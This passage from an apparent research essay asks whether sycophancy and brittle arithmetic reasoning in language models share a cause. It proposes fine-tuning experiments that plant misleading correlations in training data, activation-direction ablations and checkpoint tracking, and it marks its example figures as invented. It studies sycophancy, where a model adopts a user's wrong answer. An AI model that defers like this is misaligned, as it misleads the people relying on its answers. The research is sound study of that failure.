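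It would also take about 85 independent models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.22 from zero at the usual 5% level, but BrokenMath tested eleven. Models from the same developer share data and training methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

Differences in ability can also hide a link between the failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that more capable models are less brittle (−0.7) but more sycophantic (0.4), as Chang found on hard word problems. If the raw correlation between the failures is zero, the partial correlation controlling for ability is about 0.43. Reporting only the raw figure would hide this moderately strong relationship.

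Researchers therefore need to control for ability, but the choice of measure matters. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a safety score can largely measure ability. Conversely, if the ability score comes from a test with many disguised or altered problems, it already reflects brittle reasoning, and controlling for it would remove part of the relationship the researchers want to measure. Accuracy on the original versions of those problems would be a safer choice, although a model can also do well on them from memory.

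## Experiments that would link or separate the two

Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one thing in a model and measuring both failures than by comparing existing models. The shared-cause and separate-cause explanations predict different results for these experiments.

| Claim | Test | Result if the claim is right | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reading | Plant a misleading correlation for each failure in the training data, then add counterexamples | Each failure rises with its own correlation and falls with its own counterexamples | At least one failure doesn't respond |
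| One general habit of using easy cues | Plant only one of the two correlations | Both failures rise | Only the matching failure rises |
| Training reading | Follow both failures across the checkpoints of open models, and change the data of one stage | Both change at the same stages and respond to the same data | One changes without the other, or they move in opposite directions |
| Machinery reading | Change the components behind one failure and measure the other | Either repair reduces both failures | Each repair reduces only its own failure |

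The general habit has its own row because the statistical reading could hold even if the two shortcuts were unrelated. If the habit exists, a model that learns to rely on one easy cue also becomes more likely to rely on others. No published study appears to have tested this for sycophancy and brittle reasoning together. Gupta and colleagues found partly overlapping effects for different cues, but they leave controlled fine-tuning experiments on shared mechanisms to future work.

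### A two-by-two training experiment

The experiment starts with one open model that can solve simple comparison problems, such as these two:

- Ana has 12 apples. Ben has 7 more than Ana. How many does Ben have?
- Ana has 12 apples. She has 7 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?

The correct answers are 19 and 5. A model that follows the rule "more means add" gets the first problem right but also answers 19 to the second.

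Researchers fine-tune copies of the model on 4,000 such problems each, always with correct replies. They vary two features of the data:

- The user proposes an answer to half of the problems. These proposals are either always right or right half the time.
- The words "more" and "fewer" match the operation (adding or subtracting) either always or half the time.

Combining the two features gives four sets of training data. Half of the problems have no proposal because a copy that could always take the answer from the user would probably learn little from the wording. A wrong proposal must differ from the result of the wrong operation. For the second problem above, the user might propose 8 but never 19, because if the user proposed 19, an answer of 19 could come from either failure.

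Parts of this design already exist. Azarbal and colleagues introduced arithmetic data in which the user is always right, and Wichers and colleagues adapted it in *Inoculation Prompting*. The experiment's size is also realistic, since *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) plants a correlation in 4,038 restaurant reviews and tests for it with 4,279 counterexamples.

After training, each copy takes two tests. In the agreement test, the user proposes a wrong answer to a problem that the copy solves on its own. "More" and "fewer" match the correct operation in these problems, so the keyword rule can't cause an error. The researchers count how often the copy repeats the user's answer.

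In the keyword test, nobody proposes an answer and the wording points to the wrong operation. The researchers count an error only if it is the answer the keyword rule predicts. They also keep only problems that the copy solves when neither keyword appears, as in "Ben would need another 7 apples to match Ana's 12," which shows that the copy can still do the reasoning.

The results in the table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of agreement with wrong proposals, followed by the percentage of keyword errors.

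| Training data | Shared habit | Two independent shortcuts | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users right half the time, wording matches half the time | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Users always right, wording matches half the time | 45 / 23 | 45 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Users right half the time, wording always matches | 23 / 45 | 10 / 45 | 10 / 10 |
| Users always right, wording always matches | 69 / 69 | 45 / 45 | 10 / 10 |

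The researchers should first check that each correlation increased the failure it was meant to cause. Shuieh and colleagues found that planted patterns sometimes did little harm, especially in mathematics. A useful standard comes from Shaib and colleagues, who attribute errors to sentence structure only if a model does well when the structure fits the subject and much worse when it doesn't. If neither failure increases, the model could have learned both shortcuts but learned neither. That counts against the statistical reading for these data, but it leaves open whether the two shortcuts would have been linked if the model had learned them.

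If both failures do rise, the cross-effect distinguishes a shared habit from independent shortcuts. In the shared-habit column, wording that always matches raises agreement from 10% to 23% when users are right half the time, and from 45% to 69% when they are always right. This cross-effect averages 18.5 points, even though the wording does not make users more reliable. With independent shortcuts, it is zero.

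The interaction measures whether planting both correlations does more than the sum of planting each one. For agreement in the shared-habit column, it is

69 − 45 − 23 + 10 = 11 points.

This figure depends on the scale, so it is easy to overinterpret. The invented rates come from a rule in which a failure's own correlation adds 2 to its log-odds and the other correlation adds 1. The effects add up on the log-odds scale, so the interaction there is zero. A positive interaction on that scale would be more interesting, since it would mean that learning one shortcut made the model more responsive to the other correlation.

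A negative interaction could mean that the shortcuts compete. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image models trained with several planted shortcuts often perform between the levels they reach with each one alone. In the arithmetic experiment, a copy that already gets the answer from the user has less error left to remove by learning the keyword rule. Such competition could hide a shared habit in the last row of the table, so the second and third rows are better evidence.

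The cross-effect is also easier to measure than the interaction. Suppose rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between training runs, and each dataset gets ten runs. The standard error is then 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, for the cross-effect and twice that for the interaction. A cross-effect of 18.5 points would be more than seven standard errors from zero, while an interaction of 11 points would be just over two. Chua and colleagues averaged eight runs per model, which would be enough to detect a cross-effect of this size.

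### Other explanations for a cross-effect

Copies trained with always-right users get less practice at reading comparisons, because they can take half of the answers from the prompt. They might make more keyword errors for that reason, without having learned a general habit. To check this, the researchers can train another copy on only the 2,000 problems without proposals. If it makes as many keyword errors as they do, lost practice is the more likely explanation.

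Training could also make a copy less sure of its answers, and so easier to sway. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They use multiple-choice questions and define

gap = ln p(model's answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

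Suppose a copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the user's wrong answer 0.05. The gap, measured as the natural log of their ratio, is 2.89. When the user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.35. The gap falls to 0.54, a push of 2.35, but the copy keeps its answer. Another copy that starts at 0.70 and 0.20 has a gap of only 1.25, so the same push would make it switch. A shared habit should increase the push, whereas a loss of confidence would only reduce the starting gap. The same calculation works for keyword errors if researchers compare a problem with and without the misleading word.

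### Changing the components behind one failure

The machinery test can use an assistant with no special training. Researchers collect questions on which the model adopts a user's wrong answer and others on which it keeps the right one, then compare them to find a direction in its activations, or a set of weights, linked to adopting the wrong answer. They subtract the direction, or remove the weights, while the model solves perturbed problems that contain no user opinion. They also run the test in reverse, finding components from errors on perturbed problems and changing them while a user proposes a wrong answer. In each case, the questions the model gets wrong and those it gets right should have the same format, since a format shared only by the failures could make unrelated failures look alike.

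This test means little unless the direction also works on questions that were not used to build it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that separates giving way from holding firm. In a pilot with 13 questions, their direction seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.81. On questions they had not used to build it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

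A follow-up to that paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), applies the same standard. A direction must score at least 0.70 on held-out questions and score higher than directions built from shuffled labels. The same procedure must also find a direction known to exist, the one that separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it. Three of the eight models passed, and all three have at least 7 billion parameters.

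Removing the direction from Qwen 2.5 7B, where it had scored 0.78, lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removing it from Llama 3.1 8B, where it had only just passed the standard at 0.71, had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's score predicts whether removing it matters. This is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the result for the one that failed the standard is inconclusive. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the effect might have been as large as the 4.8-point fall in Qwen 7B. The standard is a sensible filter, but a direction that passes it may still play no part in the behaviour.

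The follow-up is also a good example of preregistration. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, listed every later change, and reported that the results refuted one of their predictions.

The cross-intervention test needs several controls.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Random directions, or random weights of similar size | Whether any disturbance would correct as many errors |
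| A second set of components found from the same failure | How much improvement to expect if the failures share everything |
| Accuracy on ordinary problems | Whether the change damages the model |
| Justified corrections and relevant added facts | Whether the model still uses information it should use |
| The same numerical precision and software throughout | Whether the computation itself changes the answers |

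The last control may seem fussy, but Aamir and Bin Adil found that lower numerical precision alone changed about one label in ten.

The first two controls give a scale for the result. Suppose that random directions correct 4% of the errors on perturbed problems, the direction for sycophancy corrects 12%, and a direction built from a separate sample of perturbed problems corrects 24%. The transfer is

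(12 − 4)/(24 − 4) = 0.4.

The sycophancy direction therefore achieves 40% of what researchers could expect from complete sharing. Without the rerun, 12% might look like a failure. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues compared the overlap between their two sets of weights with the overlap they found when they repeatedly selected weights for sycophancy.

Transfer might also work in only one direction. Giving way to a user could involve two steps, one that registers any cue and another that gives extra weight to users, while keyword errors involve only the first. If the search for sycophancy components mostly found the second step, changing those components would not affect keyword errors, but changing the components behind keyword errors could still reduce sycophancy. This result would indicate that the two problems partly share a cause, and researchers would miss it if they tested only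 one direction.

Pandey used a method that could supplement these interventions. It measures how much each connection between attention heads matters for two behaviours, then compares the results. In Gemma 2 2B, the results for sycophancy and lying had a correlation above 0.97. Comparing sycophancy with perturbed problems would also require testing ordinary questions, because some connections matter whenever a model answers anything.

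### Following both failures through training

Yang and colleagues have already measured sycophancy at each released stage of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Running perturbed problems on the same checkpoints would show whether brittle reasoning changes at the same stages. Researchers should measure different kinds of sycophancy separately, because brittle reasoning could match the timing of one and not another. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints and found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, while dropping a stated answer after a bare objection was largely absent until later training.

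Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the assistant had given it, then measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points by 2,000 steps into midtraining, the stage that first included data containing instructions.

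That is a convenient place to look for a matching rise in brittle reasoning. But the midtraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which could improve reasoning and hide the rise. A better test would train two copies from the checkpoint just before midtraining, one with the instruction data and one with ordinary text in its place. If the two failures share a cause at this stage, the instruction data should increase both.

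The neutral remark is an essential control because a model may abandon the verdict even without pressure, as Olmo 3 7B did 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a closer control, which replays the same conversation with only the line of pressure deleted.

Average rates can rise together even if the failures affect different problems. Huang and Cai therefore also record how strongly pressure affects the model on each question, which they call an item map. They predict one map from another and calculate

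I = 1 − (squared error with the other map)/(squared error without it).

Both predictions already take into account how the model responds to each question without pressure. If adding the other map reduces the squared error from 200 to 150, I is 0.25. For Tülu 3 8B, the map from its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the final model's map. A map from another model with the same base but different later training removed only 19%.

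The same method could compare the two failures within one model. For each problem, researchers would measure how much a user's wrong guess lowers the log-odds of the right answer, and how much a misleading keyword does. If both effects come from one weakness, the size of one should help to predict the size of the other, even among problems that the model is equally sure of. Predicting each effect from a repeat measurement of itself would show the best accuracy to expect.

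Developers could also add training conversations that correct a user's wrong answer, and measure errors on perturbed problems. They could then add training problems with misleading keywords, and measure how often the model agrees with a user's wrong answer. A control copy should get the same amount of extra training on ordinary examples. Chua and colleagues came close to the first experiment when they trained a model not to be swayed by users' suggestions and also measured how often an irrelevant fact in the prompt misled it.

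Another experiment would separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between base models and trained each combination with several random seeds. The models' cognitive biases mostly resembled those of other models with the same pretraining. If sycophancy varied with the fine-tuning data in such an experiment while brittle reasoning varied with the base model, the training explanation would be wrong for those models.

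Training experiments can't replace the test of internal machinery, because training can apparently make a behaviour rarer without removing the machinery behind it. Pandey reduced sycophancy by 46% to 93% in two models through preference training, yet a classifier for the shared signal transferred between behaviours as before.

### Evidence that would not count

Many processes could produce the errors called shortcuts, so applying that label to both sycophancy and brittle reasoning is not evidence that they share a cause. Neither is putting them in the same robustness benchmark. A correlation between them adds little evidence unless researchers control for general ability when comparing models, and for the model's confidence in each answer when comparing problems.

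A remedy that makes a model less responsive to suggestions can appear to fix both sycophancy and brittle reasoning. The model accepts fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, as happened when Shapira and colleagues removed weights. It may also do better on problems with irrelevant details because it ignores added text.

In the apple problem, a remark that 5 of the delivered apples are small leaves the answer at 35, but a remark that the shop threw those 5 away changes it to 30. A model that ignores both remarks gets the first version right and the second wrong. Tests of a remedy should therefore include added facts that change the answer, just as tests of sycophancy should include users who are right.

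Training a model against either sycophancy or brittle reasoning might reduce both just by making the model better at the task and surer of its answers. The result would support a shared cause only if training against one failure reduced the other by more than ordinary training on the task does for the same gain in accuracy.
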